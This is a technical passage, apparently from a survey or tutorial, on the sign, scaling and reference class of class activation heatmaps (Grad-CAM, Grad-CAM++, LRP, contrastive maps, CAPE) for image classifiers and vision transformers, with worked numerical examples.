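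Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, simplify the coefficient by dividing its numerator and denominator by the squared gradient:

$$q^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g^{kc}_{ij}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}.$$

If the second term in the denominator is small compared with 2, every coefficient is about 1/2, so the weight is about half the sum of the positive gradients. Grad-CAM with clipped gradients gives the same weight up to a constant factor, which disappears when the software rescales the map.

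In the example with 80 cells, if the active cells have a feature value of 1, the second term is 15, 4 and 2 for the three channels. Their weights become 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5, which are much closer together than Grad-CAM's. But in a real network, VGG-16, Lerma and Lucas found that the coefficients cluster around 1/2 across 10,000 photographs, so the part of the method meant to help small regions has very little effect. For one photograph, the coefficients lay between about 0.48 and 0.53, apart from outliers.

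For a network with average pooling and a linear head, the second term is $w^c_k F^k$, the channel's whole contribution to the logit. With 2,048 channels, a single contribution is usually small, so Grad-CAM++ on the last grid of such a network is close to CAM with clipped weights. In the dog example, clipping leaves only channel 1, so the map has the pattern 4, 2, 0, 0. Oh and Noh's results fit this. With their extra head and clipping on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and LayerCAM all scored 19.07% on one test with bird photographs, and Grad-CAM++ scored 18.88%.

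Lerma and Lucas also object to how the formula is derived. The derivation requires the weighted feature maps to add up to the class score. This gives only one equation per class for a huge number of unknown coefficients, so there are infinitely many solutions. The derivation gets a single answer by treating the coefficients as constants when differentiating, although they depend on the feature values. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$, when the answer is $\alpha = x$.

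They add that the formula is numerically unstable because the denominator can come close to zero. Over the 10,000 photographs, the coefficients ranged from about −1.4 million to 560,000. This instability matters less if the feature values come after a ReLU. The values then cannot be negative, so the denominator can approach zero only when the gradient is negative, and Grad-CAM++ multiplies the coefficients for negative gradients by zero.

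This instability complicates one of the original experiments. Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiplied each photograph by its heatmap, so that dark regions of the map hid the matching parts of the photograph, and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. On PASCAL VOC photographs, the average fall was 28.5% for Grad-CAM and 19.5% for Grad-CAM++. When they included negative gradients in Grad-CAM++, its average fall increased to 32.4%, and they concluded that using only positive gradients is critical. But the unclipped version also includes the coefficients that can become extremely large, and these may account for part of the increase.

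Lerma and Lucas made a cleaner comparison, using a similar test on 4,219 photographs that VGG-16 had classified correctly with a probability above 50%. They took the geometric mean of the ratio between two methods' probabilities. Compared with ordinary Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM with positive gradients was better by a factor of 1.16 and Grad-CAM++ by a factor of 1.24. Clipping the gradients therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but the coefficients still gave Grad-CAM++ a 6% advantage over Grad-CAM with positive gradients. That advantage shrank to 1% when the gradients were of the softmax probability instead of the logit. The two methods are therefore not quite equivalent for maps made from logits.

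Clipping can improve the score on this test without making the map a more accurate account of the logit. On the grid before ResNet-50's pooling, the unclipped Grad-CAM map is exact, so clipping can only make it less accurate. Clipping also tends to enlarge the bright area, which leaves more of the photograph visible. Chattopadhyay and colleagues controlled for this by showing equal areas for both methods, and Grad-CAM++ still did at least as well as Grad-CAM.

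In another test, 13 people with no background in the field chose which of two maps gave them more trust in the classifier. Over 250 photographs, Grad-CAM++ received 44% of the votes and Grad-CAM 22%. In the remaining cases, people rated the two maps the same. Both maps came from the same VGG-16, so the extra trust did not reflect a better classifier.

A method's name does not always indicate where the clipping happens. Lerma and Lucas found software that uses only positive gradients but labels the result "Grad-CAM".

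### Keeping the negatives

The simplest remedy is to leave out every ReLU and show the signed map. *Multi-Head Explainer* (2025) instead multiplies the negative weights by a factor from 0 to 1, where 0 clips them and 1 gives the signed map. With a factor of 0.5, the dog map becomes 4, 0.5, −1 and 0. Cell 2 is now positive even though it lowered the logit, so a cell's sign can depend on the factor the user chose.

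Selvaraju and colleagues show the negative evidence in a map of its own, which they call a counterfactual explanation. Their method reverses the sign of every gradient and otherwise proceeds as before:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(-\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

For "dog" in the four-cell example, this gives 0, 1, 2, 0 in the table's units. This map is the negative half of the signed map with its sign flipped, so subtracting it from the ordinary Grad-CAM map restores the signed map. If software rescales the two halves separately, the subtraction no longer works, and weak negative evidence can look as strong as the main positive evidence.

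Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the rail heatmap, passes the score back one layer at a time. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, describe a rule that treats positive and negative parts separately. Let $z_{ij}$ be the amount that unit $i$ adds to unit $j$ in the next layer, with positive part $z^+_{ij}$ and negative part $z^-_{ij}$. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, unit $i$ receives

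$$R_i = \sum_j\Big(\alpha\,\frac{z^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z^+_{i'j}} + \beta\,\frac{z^-_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z^-_{i'j}}\Big)R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1.$$

Samek and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2 and $\beta$ to −1. Because they add up to 1, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the values in the finished map add up to the score.

However, the positive and negative parts can be wrong even when their total is right. For the dog logit of 0.25, the rule assigns 0.5 of positive relevance and −0.25 of negative, while the actual channel contributions were 1.5 and −1.25. The rule's 2 to 1 ratio comes from $\alpha$ and $\beta$, not from the network, so it would be the same for any logit. The four cells receive 0.33, 0.02, −0.10 and 0, so cell 2 changes from negative to slightly positive. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the map still adds up to 0.25 but contains no negative values.

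A simpler rule distributes the relevance in proportion to $z_{ij}$, keeping its sign. On the linear head, it reproduces the exact contributions. But in earlier layers, positive and negative amounts can nearly cancel, and the rule then divides by a number close to zero. Samek and colleagues describe adding a small constant to the denominator, though the total is then no longer exact.

Negative relevance can show which parts of an image count against a class, which a clipped map cannot. Samek and colleagues mapped the evidence for a handwritten 3 being a 9. The map marked the gap at the upper left, where a stroke would have closed the loop, as evidence against 9. Deconvolution, an older method that also passes a signal back through the network, could not show this because it discards negative values along the way.

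### What a negative value can mean

A negative cell may contain a feature of a rival class. In the four-cell example, cell 3 has −2 for "dog" and 4 for "cat". Selvaraju and colleagues had this case in mind when they added the final ReLU.

A feature can also lower the class's score when no rival object is present. For example, rails may count against "boat" in a photograph of an empty track. Such a feature can even lie on the object itself, as Bae and colleagues' cat-body channel does in a photograph with no cat.

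A negative value may also correct for something else in the image. Suppose a fur channel also responds to snow, with a value of 2, and the network has learned to subtract a snow channel with the same value. The two cancel, so a snowy cell adds nothing to the "dog" score. Clipping the weights removes the correction and leaves a 2, which makes the snow look like evidence for a dog. The correction can also be in a different cell from the error, because pooling adds up the whole grid. If the fur channel is too high in bright sunlight, a negative weight on a blue-sky channel can compensate, which gives the sky a negative value even though it isn't evidence against a dog. Statisticians call a variable that helps in this way a suppressor.

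*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) points out that a highly active unit can inhibit the output, so the size of a feature value does not show whether it counts for or against a class. The paper also reports that in the early layers of ResNet-50, channels with large positive contributions tend to have large negative ones too, and that this correlation weakens through the later layers. It is therefore harder to summarise a channel with a single sign in an early layer, where the same channel may count strongly for the class in some places and strongly against it in others.

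With average pooling and a linear head, removing the features in a negative region of the last grid raises the score. Setting cells 2 and 3 to zero, for example, raises the dog logit from 0.25 to 1. Selvaraju and colleagues describe their counterfactual maps as showing regions whose removal would raise the score, but removing the pixels in a negative region may not have that effect. Blacking out a dog's body suppresses the cat-body channel there, but it may also weaken the features in the cells over the head, and the score could fall.

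It can fail even for features if more layers follow the grid. Suppose the score depends on one feature $a$ as $y = a(3-a)$. At $a = 2$ the score is 2 and the gradient is −1, so gradient times value is −2. Yet removing the feature lowers the score to 0, because the gradient describes only a small change and the score first rises and then falls with $a$. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) keeps negative values in maps for transformers and accordingly defines them by the effect of tiny changes "rather than strict counterfactual absence".

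*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves more generally that, without further knowledge of the model, the sign of a feature's value does not determine what a change in the feature would do. The result covers methods whose values add up to the model's output (relative to a baseline) and whose values for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate values. Any such method can assign a feature the same value in two models even though, near the given input, one model's output rises with the feature and the other's falls.

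The direct way to find out is to remove the region. The Grad-CAM paper includes maps made by covering one patch at a time, and for some patches the "tiger cat" score went up. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, define the effect of a region $Q$ as

$$\Delta(Q) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus Q}),$$

where $f$ is the logit and $x_{\setminus Q}$ is the image with the region replaced. A negative $\Delta$ means that the replacement raised the score. They fill the region with a very coarse version of the same image, and a black patch could give a different number or even a different sign. They also warn that a region can seem unimportant when other regions contain the same evidence.

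In large images, the search also examines regions whose removal raises the score, but the map built from it still clips their negative effects to zero.

### Colour and scale

Displaying the map can remove much of the information left after the calculation. Most software divides each map by its own maximum, so weak and strong evidence can look alike. A photograph with no boat can still produce a bright red patch for "boat", because some cell always has the highest value.

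*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends dividing all maps in a set by the same number. It uses the 99th percentile of the whole set rather than the maximum, because a single extreme value could make every other map look faint. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) similarly sets Grad-CAM values below one percentile of the set to 0 and values above a higher percentile to 1.

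Another common method is min-max scaling:

$$M'_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij} - \min M}{\max M - \min M}.$$

Min-max scaling sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. This does little harm to a clipped map whose lowest value is already zero, but in a signed map it changes the value that represents zero. The dog map of 4, −1, −2, 0 becomes 1, 0.17, 0, 0.33. Cell 4 contributed nothing but now has a third of full brightness, and cell 2, which lowered the logit, looks like weak support. If the lowest value had been −12 instead of −2, zero would be displayed as 0.75.

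*Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) describes how an exceptionally low minimum moves the whole map up, so that nearly the entire image counts as the object when the bounding box is drawn. Su and Luo use a threshold of 0.5 after min-max scaling, which is halfway between the map's lowest and highest values. If the strongest negative value is larger in magnitude than the strongest positive one, this halfway point is below zero on the original scale, and regions that count against the class can end up inside the outline.

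The shift may also explain why removing the final ReLU raised the localisation error on ImageNet from 59.7% to 75.0% in the Grad-CAM paper. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute the increase to confusion between classes. But their boxes keep only areas above 15% of the maximum, which excludes negative cells with or without the ReLU. Such a large increase would make more sense if the software had rescaled the signed maps and moved their zero.

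Min-max formulas in software often include a small constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) works out what this does to weak maps. The brightest point becomes

$$\frac{\max M - \min M}{\max M - \min M + \varepsilon},$$

which is below 0.5 whenever the range of the map is smaller than $\varepsilon$. Some of the Grad-CAM maps in its tests stayed almost entirely dark for this reason. Whether a very weak map looks bright or empty can therefore depend on a constant that the user never sees.

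Taking absolute values removes the sign. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) makes pixel maps by taking absolute values, adding up the three colour channels, capping the result at the 99th percentile and scaling it to run from 0 to 1. Applied to the dog map, absolute values give 4, 1, 2, 0, and the cell with the strongest evidence against "dog" becomes the second brightest. Such a map can show where the model is sensitive, but not in which direction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows its maps both with absolute values and with different colours for positive and negative importance.

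A sound display of a class activation map shows zero in a fixed neutral colour, such as white, and positive and negative values in two other colours, with equal intensity for equal magnitude. It uses one scale for all maps that a reader might compare, whether across images or classes, and labels the colour bar in logit units. These comparisons make sense only between maps from the same network and method, since another network's logits may have a different range.

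The caption can then account for the whole score. Counting by cell,

$$y^c = b^c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\max(M^c_{ij},0) - \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\max(-M^c_{ij},0).$$

For the four-cell network, whose bias is zero, the bias and the positive and negative totals add up to a logit of 0 + 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 for "dog" and 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 for "cat". A clipped and rescaled dog map would show one bright red cell, but not the negative evidence that cancelled three quarters of the positive evidence. When a method is not exact, as with Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the totals and the bias will not add up to the logit, and the caption should state the difference.

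## Logits, softmax and the class used for comparison

A signed map accounts for one class's logit, but the network's answer depends on how that logit compares with the others. If every logit rises by the same amount $t$, softmax returns the same probabilities, because the factor $e^t$ cancels:

$$\frac{e^{y^c+t}}{\sum_d e^{y^d+t}} = \frac{e^t e^{y^c}}{e^t\sum_d e^{y^d}} = P^c.$$

The amount can differ from image to image, as long as it is the same for all classes. In the four-cell network with dog and cat as its only classes, adding 2 to both classes' weights on channel 2 changes the dog weights from 1 and −1 to 1 and 1, and the cat weights from −1 and 2 to −1 and 4.

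| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog map, old weights | 4 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Dog map, new weights | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Cat map, old weights | −4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat map, new weights | −4 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Dog minus cat, old or new | 8 | −5 | −6 | 0 | −0.75 |

Both logits rise by 2.5, so the probabilities stay at 32% for "dog" and 68% for "cat". The two networks also agree on every other image. But cell 2, which counted slightly against "dog", is now the brightest cell in the dog map. Both dog maps are arithmetically correct, since each averages to its own network's logit. Only the contrastive map, dog minus cat, is the same for both networks.

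Oh and Noh call this effect "additive logit shift" and use "sign collapse" for the result of subtracting a large constant from every weight. Subtracting 2 from all four weights in the example turns the dog map into −4, −11, −6, 0, so a clipped map would be blank, although the probabilities are still 32% and 68%. Both effects come from the same property of softmax, which Wang and Wang (2022) had already used in *Why Not Other Classes?* to argue that a single class's weights are a poor explanation of a classification.

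### A second head with sigmoid outputs

A sigmoid converts each logit separately, so adding the same constant to every logit would change the probabilities. This is why Oh and Noh add a second head to the trained classifier, with the same design as the original but new weights and a separate sigmoid for every class. An ImageNet photograph is a positive example for one class and a negative example for the other 999. To balance them, the training loss weights the positive answer by $1-1/C$ and each negative answer by $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. The new head produces the map for the class chosen by the softmax head.

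They tested the maps on 200 bird species and 196 car models by average drop, which is how much of the class's probability is lost when the heatmap masks the photograph, so lower is better. Across two networks and five heatmap methods, the new head improved the result in 17 of 20 cases, often by a lot. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the average drop on cars fell from 56.1% to 10.0%.

The three cases that got worse were all on VGG-16. The drop grew from 31.5% to 43.6% for CAM on cars, from 37.2% to 41.6% for LayerCAM on birds, and from 31.1% to 34.0% for Grad-CAM++ on birds. The paper describes the two bird results as minor reversals and doesn't mention the car result, the largest of the three. It then concludes that the method works "without exception or trade-offs".

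The localisation results were mixed too. With CAM, the share of ImageNet photographs with the right class and a good enough box rose from 47.7% to 49.4% on ResNet-50 but stayed at 43.1% on VGG-16. With Grad-CAM, it rose from 37.0% to 44.7% on VGG-16 but fell by just under one percentage point on ResNet-50 and on InceptionV3, a successor of GoogLeNet. These results don't isolate the effect of softmax, because the new maps also use only positive weights, and clipping alone can improve a masking test result.

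The map also comes from a head that had no part in the prediction. The sigmoid head learns to separate dogs from everything else, so it may use fur. A softmax head that mostly has to separate dogs from cats may ignore fur, and the sigmoid head's map would then highlight a feature that did not affect the prediction.

Wang and Wang prove that, with two classes, training a single sigmoid output by gradient descent is equivalent to training two softmax outputs and taking the difference between their weights. The original softmax head therefore already contains the weights needed, and the dog-minus-cat map has the meaning that the sigmoid head is supposed to restore.

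### How far training leaves the weights free

Softmax permits any shared shift, but ordinary training does not produce one at random. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal{L} = -\log P^c$ for the labelled class $c$. For a linear head, the gradient with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w^c_k} = (P^c - T^c)\,F^k,$$

where $T^c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The probabilities sum to 1 and so do the labels, so the gradients for a channel sum to zero over the classes. If the four-cell picture has the label "dog", for instance, the gradients on channel 2 are −0.85 for the dog weight and 0.85 for the cat weight. Plain gradient descent raises one by as much as it lowers the other, and their average never moves from its initial value.

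Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive this from the symmetry of softmax and add the effect of weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. The gradients still cancel, so only the decay acts on the class average $\bar w_k$:

$$\bar w_k(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar w_k(0),$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. They trained VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the sums of the final layer's weights over the classes followed this curve almost perfectly. A theorem in *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) extends such results to weight decay that varies during training, in which case $\lambda t$ becomes the integral of $\lambda$ over time.

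With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, each step multiplies the average by 0.99999, so 37% of it is left after 100,000 steps. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, makes the decay about ten times as fast at the common setting of 0.9, so less than 0.01% is left after the same number of steps. The average also usually starts small. If the initial weights are independent random numbers centred on zero, their average over 1,000 classes is only about 3% of the typical size of a single weight.

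This answers much of the objection to CAM for networks trained in this way. When the class averages are zero,

$$M^c = \frac{1}{C}\sum_d (M^c - M^d),$$

so the ordinary map is already a contrastive map, with the average class as the rival. Its signs have a definite meaning, because a negative cell supports the class less than it supports the average class.

But the average class may be the wrong comparison. On ImageNet it mixes dogs with teapots and warships, so fur can look like strong evidence for "Siberian husky" even when the only serious alternative is "Alaskan malamute". The result also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If the gradients for three classes are −0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, Adam's first step moves one weight up and two down by the same distance, so their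 average changes.

Anyone with access to a linear head can remove the shift without training. Subtracting each channel's average weight across classes from all of that channel's weights leaves every probability unchanged and gives the same map for all equivalent versions of the head. In the four-cell network, the average weight on channel 2 is 0.5, and the corrected dog map is 4, −2.5, −3, 0. This is half of the dog-minus-cat map, and the same relation holds whenever there are two classes.

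### The same problem in gradients

The shared term can be any function of the image and need not come from the head's weights. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. This changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of $g$ but leaves the predictions and the loss the same. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

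They then ask why real logit gradients still tend to highlight sensible regions. They treat $e^{y^c}$ as an implicit, unnormalised estimate of how likely a picture is among pictures of class $c$, and hypothesise that if this estimate resembles the real distribution of photographs, its gradients will reflect what the class looks like. To test this, they trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that made the estimate better or worse. They then replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked as least important and measured the remaining accuracy. The network with the better estimate kept the most accuracy, followed by the ordinary network and then the network with the worse estimate.

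When the researchers used both networks' maps to choose pixels for the ordinary network, the improved network's maps even did better than the ordinary network's own. A gradient map can therefore do well on this test by reflecting what members of a class generally look like, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Srinivas and Fleuret also advise measuring changes in probability or accuracy when removing pixels, because a change in the logit may not affect the classification.

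The result about training also limits this problem. With a linear final layer, the average of all logits is $\sum_k \bar w_k F^k$ plus the average bias. If weight decay has brought the $\bar w_k$ close to zero, the average logit is almost the same for every image, so a shared function $g$ can vary little between images. The penalties in the CIFAR-100 experiment act directly on the logits, so they can still make the average logit vary.

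A deliberate change to the network can also make heatmaps computed from logits misleading. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, took a trained VGG-19, summed all channels in the top left cell of its last pooled grid, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. This did not change the probabilities. For photographs of a football, a maze and a dog, Grad-CAM maps made from the logit moved to the top left corner, while maps made from the probability stayed where they were. Further training would not remove the added term, because it has no effect on the loss.

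The position of the bright patch is puzzling, however, because Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all cells. The added term should therefore raise the weights of all channels equally and brighten every cell with active features. A method that uses separate gradients for each cell, such as HiResCAM, would produce a bright corner. With either method, the logit map changes although the classifier's predictions do not.

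### Which score to explain

Gradient methods can start from the probability, its logarithm or the difference between two logits as easily as from a single logit. The derivative of softmax connects these choices:

$$\frac{\partial P^c}{\partial y^d} = P^c(\delta_{cd} - P^d),$$

where $\delta_{cd}$ is 1 if $c$ and $d$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, uses this to prove that the Grad-CAM map for a probability, before ReLU, is a weighted sum of differences between logit maps. The table applies the formula to the dog map, in the same units as before.

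| Score | Signed map | Dog map | Affected by a shared shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | $M^c$ | 4, −1, −2, 0 | Yes |
| Difference from class $d$ | $M^c - M^d$ | 8, −5, −6, 0 | No |
| Log-probability | $\sum_d P^d(M^c - M^d)$ | 5.4, −3.4, −4.1, 0 | No |
| Probability | $P^c\sum_d P^d(M^c - M^d)$ | 1.7, −1.1, −1.3, 0 | No |

With only two classes, the last three maps have the same pattern. With more classes, the maps for the probability and the log-probability still match after rescaling, because they differ only by the factor $P^c$. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, tried both scores and could barely see a difference with Grad-CAM, but they did see one with a method that combines gradients along a path of images, where $P^c$ changes from step to step.

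The logit and the logit difference have an advantage when a linear head follows the pooling, since their maps account for the whole score once the biases are included. The difference also has a direct meaning in terms of probability:

$$y^c - y^d = \log\frac{P^c}{P^d}.$$

The dog-minus-cat map averages to −0.75, and $e^{-0.75}$ is 0.47, so the network assigns "dog" 0.47 times the probability of "cat". The maps for the probability and its logarithm do not average to their scores, because softmax is not linear.

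Lerma and Lucas generally favour the probability over the logit because training compares the probability with the label. A feature that raises all logits equally has no effect on the classification. Each logit still has a nonzero gradient with respect to that feature, while the gradient of the probability is correctly zero. They make an exception for Grad-CAM and similar methods, which may do better with logits because the gradient of a probability almost vanishes when the network is very confident.

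Cai shows such a case, in which ResNet-18 recognised an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$. The map for the logit highlighted the animal, but the map for the probability did not. Every other class's probability is close to zero, so every term in the formula's sum is too. Rescaling could restore the pattern in exact arithmetic, but single-precision numbers have only about seven significant digits, so this probability is rounded to 1.

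The opposite failure occurred in a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the boxer, but the probability map did not. Cai therefore proposes adding the logit to the log-probability. The result is close to the ordinary logit map when the network gives the class a high probability, and the comparison with other classes counts for more as that probability falls.

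But adding the logit makes the map depend on a shared shift again. In the example, the combined map is 9.4, −4.4, −6.1, 0 with the old weights and 9.4, 1.6, −2.1, 0 with the new ones. Cell 2 changes sign even though the two networks give identical probabilities. The balance between the two terms also depends on the network's confidence, so maps of two photographs may differ for that reason alone.

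### Choosing the rival

A contrastive map depends on the class used for comparison. Wang and Wang compare three choices for gradient-based maps: the average of all other classes, the strongest rival alone, and an average in which the weight of each rival $s$ is its share of the remaining probability,

$$\alpha_s = \frac{e^{y^s}}{\sum_{d\ne c}e^{y^d}} = \frac{P^s}{1-P^c}.$$

The weighted version has the same pattern as the map for the probability. Its weights always sum to 1, so it does not fade when the network is confident, provided the software computes the weights from the logits instead of starting from the probability.

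On photographs of birds, subtracting the plain average of the other classes left the Grad-CAM maps almost unchanged. Wang and Wang suggest that the many other classes cancel each other out. The result about training gives a more specific reason. If the weights for each channel sum to zero over 200 classes, the average weight for the 199 classes other than $c$ is $-w^c_k/199$, and subtracting it only multiplies the whole map by 200/199.

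Comparing a class only with its strongest rival ignores all other classes. When the two most probable classes are each other's strongest rival, their maps are exact negatives, like dog minus cat and cat minus dog. For one photograph, the classifier gave probabilities of 48% for "groove-billed ani", 25% for "fish crow" and 18% for "shiny cowbird". The weighted maps showed that the bird's head counted more for the cowbird than for the ani, which comparing only the top two did not show.

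Wang and Wang measured the effect by blurring on five datasets of similar classes, such as bird species, aircraft and dishes. They used photographs whose second most probable class had a probability above 10%, and measured only each of the top two classes' share of their combined probability. With VGG-16 on the bird dataset, the second class started with a share of 29%. When they kept only the regions that the second class's map marked as positive, its share rose to 41% with ordinary Grad-CAM and 78% with the weighted version. When they kept only the negative regions, which should have lowered the share, it rose to 42% with ordinary Grad-CAM and fell to 14% with the weighted version.

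The test suits contrastive maps because it measures a comparison between two classes. It shows that an ordinary map can mislead someone who wants to know why the network chose one bird class over another, since most of the bird is evidence for both. It doesn't show that a contrastive map explains a single logit better than an ordinary map does.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, subtract only part of the rival's logit and explain

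$$y^c - \gamma y^d,$$

with $\gamma = 0.6$ by default. They do this for three similar classes, average the results and then apply ReLU. Similar classes have similar weights in the head, though the paper's comparison of individual rivals uses the classes that the network ranked second, third and fourth. No photograph of the rival is necessary. In one example, the blue body of a blue grosbeak also supports "grandala", another blue bird, and the comparison moves the highlight from the body to the wings, where the two species differ. For a yellow bird, comparison with three different species highlighted the wing, the head and the back in turn.

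The partial subtraction removes only part of the shift, and removing all of it requires $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the dog map in the four-cell example is 6.4, −3.4, −4.4, 0 with the old weights and 6.4, −1, −2.8, 0 with the new ones. The remaining shift could matter in practice because Zhang and colleagues trained their linear heads with Adam, which does not keep the class averages fixed. The heads used features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

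Their main measure is the fall in the target's probability minus the fall in the rival's when the brightest 5% of pixels on the map are covered in the image. For Grad-CAM, the new target raised this difference from 0.174 to 0.192 on a dataset of 525 bird species and from 0.055 to 0.060 on cars. Scores on a standard deletion test, which tracks only the target's probability, hardly changed. The share of the map's brightness inside the object's box rose from 58% to 63% on a dataset of 200 bird species and from 56.1% to 56.5% on cars.

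The gain in the main measure depended on which class was used for comparison. On the 525 species, comparison with the second-ranked class gave 0.198, the third-ranked 0.178 and the fourth-ranked 0.174, the same as with no comparison. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the second-ranked class directly optimises the measure. The results support using the method to distinguish a class from a specified alternative, but they are weaker evidence that the map is more faithful in general.

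The subtraction has to come before any clipping. Subtracting the clipped cat map from the clipped dog map gives 4, −4, −4, 0 instead of 8, −5, −6, 0. If a cell has the value −1 for "dog" and −5 for "cat", the difference is 4 in favour of "dog", but both clipped maps are zero there, so subtracting them gives zero. If the finished maps are signed and on a common scale, subtracting them gives the correct result.

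### Dividing up the probability

None of these maps shows how much each region contributed to a probability. Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain in *CAPE* why there is no simple way to divide an ordinary classifier's probability among regions. The classifier averages the local logits and then applies softmax, and applying softmax in each cell before averaging gives a different result. For "dog" in the four-cell example, the usual order gives 32% and the reverse order gives 38%.

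CAPE changes the classifier so that the split is exact. It turns the local logits in each cell into probabilities and takes a weighted average over the cells:

$$\hat P^c = \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,\frac{e^{\ell^c_{ij}}}{\sum_d e^{\ell^d_{ij}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{e^{\bar\ell_{ij}}}{\sum_{p,q} e^{\bar\ell_{pq}}},$$

where $\bar\ell_{ij}$ is the average of all classes' local logits in the cell. Each term in the first sum is one cell's share of the class's probability. In a photograph of a husky, for example, CAPE gave 12.8% to "Siberian husky" and 10.9% to "Alaskan malamute", and the differences between the cells' shares add up to the gap of 1.9 percentage points.

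The shares are never negative, so evidence against a class appears only as a small share, or as a negative difference between two classes' shares. CAPE still divides a cell's probability among the classes when the cell contains no evidence. If CAPE reuses the four-cell network's weights, it gives "dog" a probability of 17%, and about a third of that comes from cell 4, where every feature is zero. With 1,000 classes, such a cell would contribute much less to each class.

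The cell weights $s_{ij}$ depend on the average logit, which ordinary softmax ignores. After the harmless change to channel 2, CAPE's probability for "dog" would fall from 17% to about 0.7%. Chowdhury and colleagues reused the trained weights of a real ImageNet classifier, once with equal cell weights and once with $s_{ij}$, and the accuracy was 74.01% both times. This would be expected if weight decay had brought the class averages close to zero, because every cell would then have nearly the same $s_{ij}$. On birds the two versions differed, at 79.0% and 80.6%.

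To reduce the loss of accuracy, Chowdhury and colleagues train the CAPE head to imitate the original classifier's probabilities. With ResNet-50, the best CAPE versions reached 74.6% accuracy on ImageNet and 82.2% on birds, compared with 76.1% and 83.3% for the original classifier. CAPE's confidence was often much lower. For one photograph of a German shepherd, CAPE gave the correct class a probability of 32.9%, compared with 73.9% from the original head.

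CAPE maps separate similar classes well. With CAPE fitted to an existing network, the bright areas for the two most probable classes on ImageNet had an average IoU of 11%, compared with 84% for CAM. Some of this separation comes from the design, because the classes split a fixed total in each cell. The μ-CAPE variant uses the values from before the softmax to restore regions that several classes share. It did better than CAPE on average drop (12.7% compared with 17.5% on ImageNet), but its values no longer add up to the prediction.

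CAPE's exact split applies only to CAPE's own predictions. Its new head disagrees with the original head on enough images that Chowdhury and colleagues warn against using CAPE maps to explain the original classifier.

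## Heatmaps for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a photograph into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16, a common version, cuts a 224 by 224 photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a token of 768 numbers. It also adds a class token, which starts out the same for every photograph. All 197 tokens then pass through 12 blocks of layers. In the standard design, the classification head uses only the class token from the last block.

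Tokens exchange information through attention. In each block, the network computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it compares that token's query with every token's key, turns the results into weights with softmax, and adds up the value vectors with those weights:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},$$

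where $d$ is the length of a query. Several such calculations, called attention heads, run side by side. The block adds their combined output to the old token, then passes each token through a small network of its own. A convolution combines only neighbouring positions, but attention can carry information between opposite corners of the photograph in the very first block.

A vision transformer can average its patch tokens instead of using a class token. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the architecture, reports that this works about as well, given a suitable learning rate. With averaging and a linear head, the CAM identity holds for tokens as it does for cells. It fails with a class token because the head never receives the final patch tokens. The logit's gradient with respect to those tokens is zero, so a Grad-CAM map made from the last block's output would be blank,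 and the user has to take the features from an earlier point in the network.

### Where a token's information comes from

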